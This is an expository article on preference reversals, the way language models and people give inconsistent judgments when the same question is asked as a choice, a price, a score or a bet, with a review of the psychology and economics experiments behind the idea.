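# Preference reversals and format dependence in language model judgments

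## One question asked in several forms

People now use large language models as judges. They ask a model how likely an event is, what a flight is worth to a particular traveller, or which of two essays is better. They also choose the form of the answer, called the response mode, which can be a probability, a price, a score, a ranked list, a choice between two options, or a decision to take or refuse a bet. A model may favour option A in one response mode and option B in another, even when both questions would ordinarily be understood as calling for the same judgment. This is a preference reversal if the disagreement is systematic rather than a chance difference between two samples. Psychologists have documented preference reversals in people since about 1970, mostly with gambles.

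Format dependence matters in practice because one piece of software may use the same model in several modes. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, opens with an imaginary small business that uses a model to sort its sales leads. Lead A has an 80% chance of bringing in a $300 job, and lead B has a 20% chance of bringing in a $1,400 job. When the owner asks which lead to call first, the model recommends A. When the owner asks in a separate session what price to sell each lead for, the model puts the higher price on B. An owner who followed both answers would call A first but sell it for less than B. Real systems run the same risk. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) describes programs such as LISTEN and LILO, which take a person's description of what they want, query a model about the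 options, and turn its judgments into utilities or rankings that another procedure acts on.

### The response modes

The table shows two questions phrased in each mode. One is about uncertainty (whether a new bridge, or a new tunnel, will open by June), and the other is about value (how good leads A and B are).

| Response mode | Uncertainty | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | What is the probability that the bridge opens by June? | How many dollars will lead A bring in on average? |
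| Price | What is the least you would accept for a ticket that pays $100 if the bridge opens by June? | What is the least you would accept for lead A? |
| Pointwise score | How likely is the bridge to open by June, from 0 to 100? | How good is lead A, from 1 to 5? |
| Ranked list | Order these projects from likeliest to least likely to open by June. | Order these leads from best to worst. |
| Pairwise choice | Which is likelier to open by June, the bridge or the tunnel? | Which lead should we call first? |
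| Bet | Will you take a bet that wins 4 points if the bridge opens by June and loses 1 if it does not? | Will you give up a sure $200 for lead A? |

Prompts in real experiments look much like these. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) asks models that grade text for a verdict on a response in one word (accept or reject), on a scale from 1 to 5, on a scale from 0 to 100, or by comparison with a second response. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses the bet mode in a prompt about a scientific study with two conditions. Accepting the bet wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the true average outcome is higher under condition A, and loses 1 point otherwise.

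A bet that wins g points with probability p and loses 1 point otherwise breaks even when p × g = 1 − p, or p = 1/(g + 1). The four bets therefore break even at 5%, 10%, 20% and about 33%. A model that states a probability of 15% and bets to maximize its average points should accept the first two and refuse the others. If it refuses all four, its bets are inconsistent with its stated probability.

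### What ties the answers together

For judgments of value, the modes are linked by expected value or, more generally, by a utility function. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. Lead A's is 0.8 × $300 = $240, and lead B's is 0.2 × $1,400 = $280. (The LessWrong post describes the two as equal, which is slightly off.) An owner who cared only about average takings would call B first.

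Recommending A need not be a mistake, though, because the owner may dislike risk. A utility function can represent this by assigning each outcome a number for how good it is. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, ranks actions by the probability-weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose the utility of a sum of money is its square root. Lead A then scores 0.8 × √300, or about 13.9, and lead B scores 0.2 × √1,400, or about 7.5. The price of each lead is the sure sum with the same utility, which is about $192 for A and $56 for B. This cautious owner picks A and prices A higher, while an owner who follows expected value picks B and prices B higher. No owner who maximizes expected utility and prefers more money to less will pick A and price B higher.

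Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same ordering of the options. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic pairs it with description invariance, which requires that the ordering not depend on how the options are described. He points out that preferences can be represented as maximising utility only if both hold.

A utility function also requires transitivity, meaning that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z. Preferences inferred from prices or scores are always transitive because numbers are ordered, but pairwise choices can violate transitivity. For example, X could be a 40% chance of $5.00, Y a 36% chance of $5.50, and Z a 32% chance of $6.00. Someone who picks the bigger prize when the chances are within 5 points of each other, and the better chance otherwise, will pick Y over X and Z over Y, but X over Z.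 No assignment of a single number to each gamble can reproduce all three choices.

A reversal between choosing and pricing implies a circular preference if each price is taken at face value. Suppose a model picks lead A over lead B but prices A at $200 and B at $250. Then $200 is as good as A, A is better than B, B is as good as $250, and $250 is better than $200, which makes $200 better than itself. As Slovic explains, either the preferences really are intransitive, or choosing and pricing measure different things, or both.

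A single probability distribution links the different forms of a question about uncertainty. A model that gives the bridge a 70% chance of opening and the tunnel 50% should also pick the bridge as more likely to open, and should price the bridge ticket higher if the two tickets pay the same.

### How a model produces an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. At a temperature of 1 it picks at random according to these probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most probable token.

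A single answer can hide large changes in a model's choice probabilities. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, imagine a model choosing between two brands of diapers at temperature 0, after one brand cuts its price. The answer switches if the probability of choosing that brand rises from .49 to .51, but stays the same if it rises from .01 to .49, a shift 24 times as large.

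Separate queries also share no memory. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so a developer who wants the model to take account of earlier exchanges has to send them again with each request. A person who has just chosen lead A remembers the choice when the experimenter asks for prices, and may bring the prices into line with it. A model queried in two stateless calls has no record of the choice when it gives the price, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the same" respondent gave both answers. The counterpart of a person's answer is a distribution over answers, which experimenters estimate by asking the same question many times. They then compare the distribution of choices with the distribution of prices.

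The width of the distribution depends on the model and the task. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, had four older open models rate 144 conditional statements from 0 to 100, five times each, at temperature 1. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between statements rather than between runs, ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. Rerunning a question usually changed these models' ratings only a little.

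### Stated probabilities and word probabilities

A model's "confidence" can refer to two different quantities. A stated probability is one the model writes out, as in "90%". A word probability is the one the model assigns to the tokens of its answer while generating them. The stated number is also generated as tokens. A written "95" consists of a 9 and a 5, and another run might produce an 85. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses the fact that each digit has a probability distribution over alternatives.

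The two quantities can be far apart. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average word probability on the same items. The two can also be only weakly related across items. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that an answer's word probabilities explained only 4.9% of the variance in the confidence stated in the same run.

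The probability a model assigns to the words of its answer depends on the text before them, so it has no obvious claim to be a truer measure of the model's confidence than the probability the model states. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models and four question-answering datasets, held each answer fixed, and changed only the text in front of it. When the answer followed the bare question, its tokens had an average probability of .149. When it followed the prompt under which the model had originally written it, which asked for a best guess and a probability, the average was .732. The change also affected how well word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer scored above a wrong one rose from .568 to .757, compared with a constant .702 for stated probabilities. Word probabilities were therefore worse than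 stated ones at separating right answers from wrong ones after the bare question, and better after the original prompt.

Many current models write a passage of reasoning before they answer, and developers can adjust how much. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists effort levels from "none" to "xhigh" and gives the length of the hidden reasoning as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The software draws this reasoning at random, like any other text, and the answer depends on it. The reasoning may make A almost certain in one run and B almost certain in the next, so word probabilities from a single run can make the model look far more settled than it is. Averaging over runs corrects this. Sun and Zhang prove that, when the draws follow the model's probabilities, the average word probability of each option equals the long-run share of runs that choose it.

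More reasoning seems to make answers more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a test by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, including transitivity, but markedly better compliance from models that used additional reasoning tokens. According to the LessWrong post, however, providers' reasoning settings change several things at once, so comparing two settings does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

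### Noise, wording and error

Since answers vary from call to call, some disagreement between modes will appear by chance. To separate this from systematic disagreement, Ford and colleagues split each numerical answer into three parts: the value implied by the single utility function that best fits all the answers, a persistent discrepancy, and a random error that averages out to zero. Suppose a model's prices for a flight scatter between $280 and $320 around an average of $300, while its comparisons with other flights imply $350. A hundred more calls would make the estimate of the $300 average more precise, but the $50 gap would remain.

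Choices are trickier, because repeating a choice gives a percentage rather than an amount. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that a respondent with stable preferences can favour an option more often in one mode than in the other. Suppose a gamble is worth exactly $15 to a respondent, and the alternative is a sure $16. Errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of $4 in choosing and $1 in pricing. The respondent takes the sure $16 in about 60% of choices, but prices the gamble below $16 about 84% of the time. If the answers are paired at random, the respondent chooses the gamble but prices it below $16 in 34% of pairs, and chooses the sure $16 but prices the gamble above it in only 10%. This imbalance looks like a preference reversal, even though the gamble's underlying value to the respondent stays at $15.

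However, O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that errors of this kind cannot put the two majorities on opposite sides if the respondent has one stable value and the errors are symmetric. The result depends on symmetry. If a respondent prices the same gamble at $14 nine times in ten and at $24 the tenth time, the average is still $15, but 90% of the prices imply a preference for a sure $14.50 over the gamble. In direct choices with symmetric errors, the same respondent would usually choose the gamble. With a model, an experimenter can at least check the whole distribution of prices for such a tail.

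Human experiments rarely permit this test because they pool many people who each answer once or twice. In a mixed population, the majority answer can reverse between forms of a question even if each person's preferences are stable. Anyone can query a model a hundred times, but it is less clear whether those calls amount to one respondent. The LessWrong post raises the possibility that a model samples different response patterns, each coherent in itself, under different prompts. If so, the looser standard for crowds may be the right one for models.

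Sensitivity to wording and order is a separate problem, and more sampling does not remove it. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) covers models that compare two passages for relevance and sometimes change their verdict when the passages are swapped. In around 75% of those cases, the model's confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders. These changes are unlikely to be random, but they are not reversals between response modes, since both verdicts are pairwise choices. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) mentions that ranked lists are also sensitive to presentation order, list length and framing. Changing the response mode always changes the wording too, so experimenters can attribute a disagreement to the mode only if they show that it persists across several wordings and both orders.

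These comparisons also need questions that are equivalent. Orth and colleagues used the sentence "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working." The television may be very likely to work if Mark is wearing socks, but the sentence is still odd to assert. A model that rates the sentence 95 for probability and 20 for acceptability has answered two different questions on the same scale.

Finally, a model whose answers are consistent with each other can still be inaccurate. It could state 70% for the bridge and 50% for the tunnel, price its tickets to match, choose the bridge every time, and be badly wrong about both projects. It could also be poorly calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 70% don't happen about 70% of the time. But a reversal does imply an error. If the model states those numbers and then names the tunnel as likelier, we can tell before June that at least one of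 its answers is mistaken.

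## Preference reversals in people and how they were explained

In 1968 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, reported that people weigh the features of a gamble differently depending on how they are asked to evaluate it. Their choices between gambles and ratings of attractiveness depended mainly on the probabilities of winning and losing, while the prices they set depended mainly on the amounts of money. This suggested that researchers could deliberately produce contradictory preferences by pairing a gamble that has a high probability of a small prize (a P-bet) with one that has a low probability of a large prize (a $-bet). The same person might choose the P-bet but put the higher price on the $-bet.

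### The first experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested for preference reversals in three experiments, using a design that researchers have since repeated with language models. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between P-bets and $-bets of nearly equal expected value, without playing for money. One P-bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The paired $-bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. After about an hour of other work, the students imagined that they owned a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

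The students chose the P-bet about half the time, and when they did, they usually went on to price the $-bet higher. The opposite reversal, choosing the $-bet and pricing the P-bet higher, was rare. The table gives the rates of both reversals for all three experiments and for a later one in Las Vegas.

| Experiment | People | Stakes | Chose the P-bet, then priced the $-bet higher | Chose the $-bet, then priced the P-bet higher |
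|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (selling prices) | 173 | Imaginary | 83% of P-bet choices | 6% of $-bet choices |
| Second (buying prices) | 66 | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Third (selling prices) | 14 | Real | 56% | 11% |
| Las Vegas (selling prices, favourable bets) | 44 | Real | 81% | 10% |

In the second experiment, students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept. People generally ask more as sellers than they offer as buyers, and the gap was largest for $-bets. Selling prices for $-bets averaged $3.56 above expected value in the first experiment, while buying prices averaged 4 cents below it in the second. With less overpricing, students made fewer of the predicted reversals.

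In the third experiment, fourteen students each worked alone with an experimenter and played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. They made every choice and stated every price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Despite these chances to be consistent, most of them reversed at least once.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed 11 of these students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. If gentler persuasion failed, the experimenter described a money pump. Suppose a student prices the $-bet at $5 and the P-bet at $4, but prefers to play the P-bet. The experimenter sells the student the $-bet for $5, swaps it for the P-bet, and buys the P-bet back for $4. The student is now $1 poorer and owns the same bets as before, so the experimenter can start again. Six students changed an answer after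 a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the money pump. Two refused to change any answers and insisted that the originals reflected their true feelings.

Lichtenstein and Slovic used a simple model to test whether careless answering could explain the reversals. In the model, a student truly prefers the P-bet with probability p, and choosing and pricing have separate error rates, so choosing can be noisier than pricing. The frequencies of the four possible combinations of answers then determine p(1 − p). The three experiments gave values between .27 and .32, but p(1 − p) cannot be larger than .25. The model comes closest at p = .5, where it predicts that the two kinds of reversal are equally common, and they clearly weren't. The model also assumes that error rates are the same for everyone, which matters a good deal for later arguments about noise.

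Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downward for everything else, usually by too little. A 99% chance of $4 needs almost no adjustment, while a 33% chance of $16 needs a lot, so people overprice the $-bet. Choosing between bets has no such starting point. Results from the 49 pairs of bets in the second experiment fit this account. The larger the $-bet's prize was relative to the P-bet's, the more students priced the $-bet above the P-bet (a correlation of .55), but the ratio had no relation to how many chose the P-bet (−.03). The difference in possible losses was strongly related to choices (.82) but not to prices.

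Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972; journal version 1973), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, ran the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. A professional dealer ran the game, and 44 people, seven of them dealers, completed it with their own money. A game lasted from one to four hours, and results ranged from a win of $83.50 to a loss of $82.75. One P-bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The bet paired with it gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. As the table shows, reversals were about as common as among the students in the first experiment.

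The casino game also included unfavourable bets, which mirrored the favourable ones with wins and losses exchanged. These helped to rule out two other explanations for the reversals: that players asked high prices out of a bargaining habit, or that they liked playing more than selling. Either motive would raise the prices of unfavourable bets too. That would work against the reversal Lichtenstein and Slovic expected for these bets, in which players choose the $-bet but pay more to be rid of it. This reversal still followed 76% of choices of the $-bet. The figure leaves out about a third of the unfavourable pairs, mostly because a player had put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other.

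### The economists' objections

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that these results threatened economists' models of choice, not just theories of gambling, because it is unclear what those models describe if the order of a person's preferences depends on how someone asks. The abstract of *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they started from thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including the worry that people behave oddly when they know the experimenter is a psychologist. They used special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and for changes in people's winnings, checked for strategic bargaining, and had economists run the sessions. Reversals persisted,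 and in their data people with real incentives reversed more often than people without them.

Other economists raised the stakes further. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel used larger face values and gave the two bets in a pair different expected values. Reilly put the money on a desk in front of the participant and found a somewhat lower rate of reversal, but neither experiment eliminated the effect.

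A subtler objection concerned the way experimenters encouraged honest prices. In the usual procedure, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak introduced in 1964, the participant names a selling price and the experimenter draws a random counteroffer. If the counteroffer is at least as high as the price, the participant sells the bet for the counteroffer, and otherwise plays the bet. Someone who thinks a bet is worth $5 does best to say $5, because asking $7 risks turning down an offer of $6 and asking $3 risks selling for $4.

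However, this advice depends on the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. Naming a price creates such a mixture, with some chance of playing the bet and some chance of receiving a random sum of cash. People who satisfy the axiom can consider each possible counteroffer separately, but people who violate it may care about the mixture as a whole, and the price that gives them the best mixture need not be what the bet is worth to them. Karni and Safra showed in 1987 that such people could produce apparent reversals while holding transitive preferences. Holt had made a related point in 1986 about experiments that pay for one decision picked at random. Paying this way turns the session into one large gamble, so a person who violates independence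 may not answer each question as if it stood alone.

The objection let economists keep transitivity by giving up a less central axiom, but it fits some of the evidence badly. Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment used no counteroffers and did not pay participants for any decision, and it produced the highest reversal rate of their three experiments.

### Separating intransitivity from mispricing

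Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, answered the objection by dropping the disputed mechanism. In their payment scheme, only the order of a participant's prices mattered. Participants who got to play a bet played either the one they had chosen or the one they had priced higher. There was no counteroffer to exploit, and anyone who ranked the two bets consistently should have given the same ranking in both tasks. The usual reversals still appeared, at a rate of 40 to 50%.

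Tversky and colleagues also wanted to know how many reversals reflect circular preferences and how many reflect prices that disagree with choices. They had participants choose between each bet and a cash amount fixed in advance, then analysed the reversals in which this amount fell between the prices participants had given the two bets.

Suppose, as before, that someone picks lead A over lead B but prices A at $200 and B at $250, and that the preset amount is $225. If prices and choices agree, this person should take $225 over A, and B over $225. The preferences then form a cycle, because the person prefers A to B, B to $225, and $225 to A. With any other pair of answers, at least one price disagrees with a choice.

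| A or $225? | B or $225? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $225 | B | Intransitive preferences |
| $225 | $225 | B is overpriced |
| A | B | A is underpriced |
| A | $225 | A is underpriced and B is overpriced |

Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive, which counted against theories that explained reversals by abandoning transitivity, such as the regret theory of Loomes and Sugden. Nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the $-bet alone, and about a quarter came from the two patterns in which people underpriced the P-bet. "Overpriced" here means that the price is higher than the person's choices imply. The test does not establish that the choices are right and the prices wrong.

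Tversky and colleagues found the same pattern with payments that involved no risk. They offered participants $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In direct choices, 74% took the earlier payment. But when participants stated the smallest immediate payment they would accept in exchange for each, 75% put the higher price on the later one. More than half of the responses were reversals, mostly because people overpriced the later payment. An explanation based on how people combine probabilities cannot easily account for this result.

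Researchers still dispute what causes preference reversals. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, found reversals over time at similar rates, even after adjusting for considerable variability and imprecision in people's answers, but they disagreed with the 1990 account of what causes most reversals. One weakness of the preset-cash test is that it sorts people by individual answers, which might have been different on another day.

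### Why prices and choices weigh things differently

The leading psychological explanation of overpricing is scale compatibility. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky proposed that a feature of an option counts for more when it is expressed in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prize carries extra weight when people set a price. They argued that this happens because translating a probability into dollars takes extra mental work, which adds error and may weaken the probability's influence, and because being asked for a dollar amount draws attention to whatever is already in dollars.

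If the shared units are responsible, non-cash prizes should produce fewer reversals. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this with prizes such as a week's pass to every cinema in town or a dinner for two at a good restaurant. Reversals fell from 41% with cash prizes to 24% with these. Schkade and Johnson recorded how long people looked at each piece of information on a computer screen. People who reversed spent a larger share of their time on payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while people who did not reverse showed little difference.

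Compatibility explains why people give the prize more weight when they set prices. The prominence effect, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed in 1988, concerns choices. They suggested that the more important feature of an option counts more when people choose than when they match, which means adjusting one option until it is as good as another. In one of their problems, highway safety programme X saved more lives than the alternative but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose between the two, 67% of people chose X. Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. X cost $55 million in the full table, so someone who filled in $40 million would presumably reject it at $55 million. By that reasoning, only 4% of those who filled in a number favoured X. People can easily justify choosing the programme that saves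 more lives, but to fill in a number they have to say how much money a life is worth.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic put both effects into a family of models that they called contingent weighting. In its simplest form, the value of an option in response mode m is

V = α(m) × f(first feature) + β(m) × g(second feature),

where f and g stay the same and only the weights α and β change with the mode. The leads from the imaginary business show how little the weights need to change. Let f and g be logarithms of the probability and the prize. Lead A's probability is four times lead B's, which gives it an advantage of log 4, or about 1.39. Lead B's prize is about 4.7 times lead A's, an advantage of about 1.54. If probability and prize have equal weight, B wins. If probability gets 1.2 times the weight of the prize, A's advantage becomes 1.66 and A wins. A person who weighs the two equally when pricing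 and leans slightly towards probability when choosing will therefore reverse.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) obtained data that did not fit contingent weighting, and argued that the response mode changes the rule people use to combine information rather than the weights. Under certain conditions, people's attractiveness ratings looked like a sum of subjective probability and utility, and their prices looked like a product of the two. Suppose a P-bet scores .8 for probability and .3 for utility, while a $-bet scores .4 and .65. The P-bet has the larger sum (1.10 against 1.05), so it gets the higher rating, and the $-bet has the larger product (.26 against .24), so it gets the higher price. On this account, a person can hold fixed views about how likely and how good each outcome is and still rank the bets differently, because they combine those views differently when rating and when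 pricing.

Both effects also occur outside gambles. Irwin, Slovic, Lichtenstein and McClelland had people compare an improvement in air quality with a better computer. People tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher dollar value on the computer, and 41% of them reversed their preference. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that there are nobler reasons for preferring clean air, while computers already have prices.

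### Judging options together or alone

Choosing also differs from pricing in that people compare two bets side by side when they choose, but usually price them one at a time. One of the students in the roulette experiment said that his valuation of a $-bet "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee separated this difference from the form of the answer. He asked people how much they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one in good condition, about $24 against $20. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, about $27 against $19. Everyone answered with a price, so the shared-units explanation cannot apply. Hsee argued that some features are hard to evaluate in isolation.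 Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. People who see both dictionaries can judge the number of entries by comparing them.

A standard comparison of choices with prices therefore changes both the response mode and whether the options are shown together. To isolate the response mode, an experimenter has to also collect prices with both options shown together, or vary the two factors separately. The same problem affects any comparison between pointwise scores and pairwise choices.

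### Probabilities that depend on the description

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, makes a similar point about judgments of probability. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description brings to mind some amount of evidence, called its support s. The judged probability that A is true, and not B, is

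P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Breaking a description into its parts tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, people gave an average probability of 58% that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%.

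Listing the ways an event could happen can reverse which of two outcomes people judge more likely. Suppose "the bridge opens by June" has a support of 6 and "the bridge is late" has a support of 4, so the judged probability of a delay is 40%. If the delay is instead described as "a strike, a flood or a shortage of money holds up the bridge, or something else does", and its support rises to 7, the judged probability rises to about 54%, although the two descriptions cover the same outcomes. Strictly speaking, this violates description invariance, not procedure invariance, but it resembles a preference reversal in that people seem to assemble the judgment from whatever the question brings to mind.

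### Constructed preferences

*Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter that Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein first published in 1980, begins by questioning an "article of faith": that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about the value of things, and that careful questions can bring out these opinions without changing them. By 1995 Slovic had described an alternative, in which people facing important, complex or unfamiliar decisions construct preferences on the spot rather than consult a master list, and the question helps determine how they do so. They may start from a number and adjust it, rely on the most important feature, ignore whatever the options have in common, or look for a way of seeing the problem in which one option is better in every respect.

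Slovic illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires, taken from Tversky and Thaler. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research best fits the third umpire's view.

The thesis allows for some preferences to be already settled. In 1991 Fischhoff described a range of positions. At one end, people have articulated values, meaning a considered answer to almost any question about what they want, so an interviewer only needs to ask clearly and avoid biasing the reply. At the other end, people have only basic values, a few general commitments such as avoiding pain or treating others fairly, and have to work out what these imply for each new question. Someone may know how much they like their usual coffee but have only basic values to go on when asked in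 a survey what a wetland is worth. An interviewer who assumes articulated values may record an answer the person has hardly thought about, while one who assumes basic values has to help the person think and may influence the answer.

That risk matters in practice because governments use surveys of this kind to value environmental damage. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommended that survey designers see themselves as architects rather than archaeologists, helping people build a defensible value from its parts. The philosopher MacLean raised a similar problem with informed consent in medicine. If a patient's preference forms while the doctor explains the options, the doctor cannot simply leave the decision to the patient.

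Simon and coauthors (2008) studied how people's preferences shift while they are making a decision. The shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment, and within 15 minutes in another. The researchers concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later decisions.

Reversals alone do not settle which umpire is right. A person who had a stable value for each bet but consistently overstated the value of large prizes when naming a price would also show reversals. This person resembles the umpire who calls pitches as he sees them. Someone defending that reading would want to identify a response mode in which people report their stable values without distortion, and some economists propose choosing between the bets.

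Choices can also shift with context. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* describes 22 studies in which context generally affected choices more than stated prices. In one study, people compared two macarons with three that would arrive a week later. When the first delivery was immediate, 43% chose the three macarons, compared with 88% when both deliveries were about a year away. Among people who instead stated how much they would pay, the share who valued the three macarons more rose only from 76% to 88%. The proposed explanation is that people naming a price think of what similar things cost in shops and anchor their answers to those costs, which are not part of the question. If so, neither choosing nor pricing is a neutral way to measure preferences, and which is more stable depends on what is for sale.

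### Discovered preferences

Plott interpreted the same experiments differently. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but may not express them when a task is new. At first they respond on impulse or with a rough rule. With practice, feedback and sufficient incentives, they make considered choices that reflect their preferences. Under this hypothesis, the reversals that psychologists record in a single session would be mistakes caused by inexperience with the task.

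The best evidence that reversals can be eliminated comes from markets. Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But Knez and Smith still observed reversals when they let people trade bets, as did Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien when they ran people through a money pump.

Even the successful experiments leave open whether people discovered a preference they already had or learned a new rule. A person who has lost money several times to a money pump will learn to price the $-bet below the P-bet, or else to choose the $-bet, and the reversal would disappear in either case. If people discover existing preferences, the same person should reach roughly the same values by different routes, for example after starting from high prices or from low ones, whereas if people construct their preferences,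 the values should depend on the route.

In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott also gives a more modest defence of the theory. He accepts that direct tests can reject it, but says economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. The theory helps economists explain bidding and speculation and design new institutions. This is a good reason to keep using it, but it has little bearing on whether a particular person had a preference between two bets before being asked to choose or price them.

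### Noise and difficult comparisons

More recent work has revived the idea that stable preferences lie behind the reversals. The simplest version attributes them to random error. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 test assumed that error rates were the same for everyone. If the rates can differ between people, stable preferences can produce results close to those of the first experiment. Suppose 12% of the students truly preferred the P-bets and always answered accordingly. The other 88% truly preferred the $-bets and always priced them higher, but were so unsure when choosing that they picked the P-bet 45% of the time. The predicted reversal would then occur in about 40% of all pairs, and the opposite reversal would never occur. The observed figures were 42.5% and 3%.

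The problem with this explanation is that people who choose almost at random should feel nearly indifferent. After each choice, the students rated the strength of their preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Their ratings averaged 3.10 when they chose the P-bet but later priced the $-bet higher, and 3.06 when they chose the P-bet and later priced it higher too.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied similar reasoning to hundreds of experiments. Their first dataset contains 323 earlier comparisons of choices with valuations, and their second contains 424 from two recent projects that had collected both for other purposes. In 70 to 80% of these experiments, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing than when valuing, consistent with the classic result. But after allowing for noise and for differences between people, O'Donoghue and colleagues could statistically rule out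 stable preferences in only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second, even under their strongest assumptions.

This test is weak because it uses only two percentages from each experiment, and many different populations could have produced them. The second dataset also links each person's choices to the same person's valuations. When O'Donoghue and colleagues used those links, and assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The older literature would predict that choices are more cautious than valuations, but this was true in only about half of the groups, and valuations were more cautious in the other half. People tended to be more cautious when choosing than when valuing if the alternatives were a sure sum and a gamble with two outcomes, and less cautious if the gamble had three. When both options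 were two-outcome gambles, as in the original experiments, there was no systematic difference. Those gambles did not come from studies designed to produce reversals, so the result does not overturn the earlier findings about P-bets and $-bets, but it does suggest that people don't choose safely and price riskily as a general rule.

Another explanation is that some options are hard to compare. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024, updated October 2026) models a person who has stable values but gets only a noisy signal about which of two options is better. The signal is clearer when the difference in value is large relative to how dissimilar the options are. A 25% chance of $27 (and otherwise $3) is easy to compare with a 20% chance of $20 (and otherwise $3.20), because the first gamble gives a higher chance of a larger prize and its lower prize is only $0.20 smaller.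 A sure $9 is much harder to compare with the second gamble, because it offers more certainty but a smaller top prize. In the paper's data, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on a repeated question when the tradeoff was hardest than when it was easiest.

In the model, noise makes choices between two options less reliable without biasing them, but it does bias prices. When people cannot tell how a bet compares with a range of possible prices, their valuations drift towards the middle of that range. People can price a P-bet accurately because it is almost a sure sum, but a $-bet is very unlike a sure sum and so is harder to price. Suppose the P-bet is worth $9 to someone, the $-bet is worth $8, and the possible prices run from $0 to $30. The price of the P-bet stays near $9, while that of the $-bet may drift up from $8 to $11. This person will usually choose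 the P-bet and yet price the $-bet higher.

The account implies that reversals should disappear if people value the bets in units that change which one is easier to compare. Instead of asking participants for a price, Shubatt and Yang asked what chance of winning a fixed prize would be as good as the bet. A $-bet resembles a small chance of a large prize, so it is no longer the harder bet to compare. The overall reversal between valuations and choices disappeared. The same happened with delayed payments when people stated a delay instead of an immediate sum.

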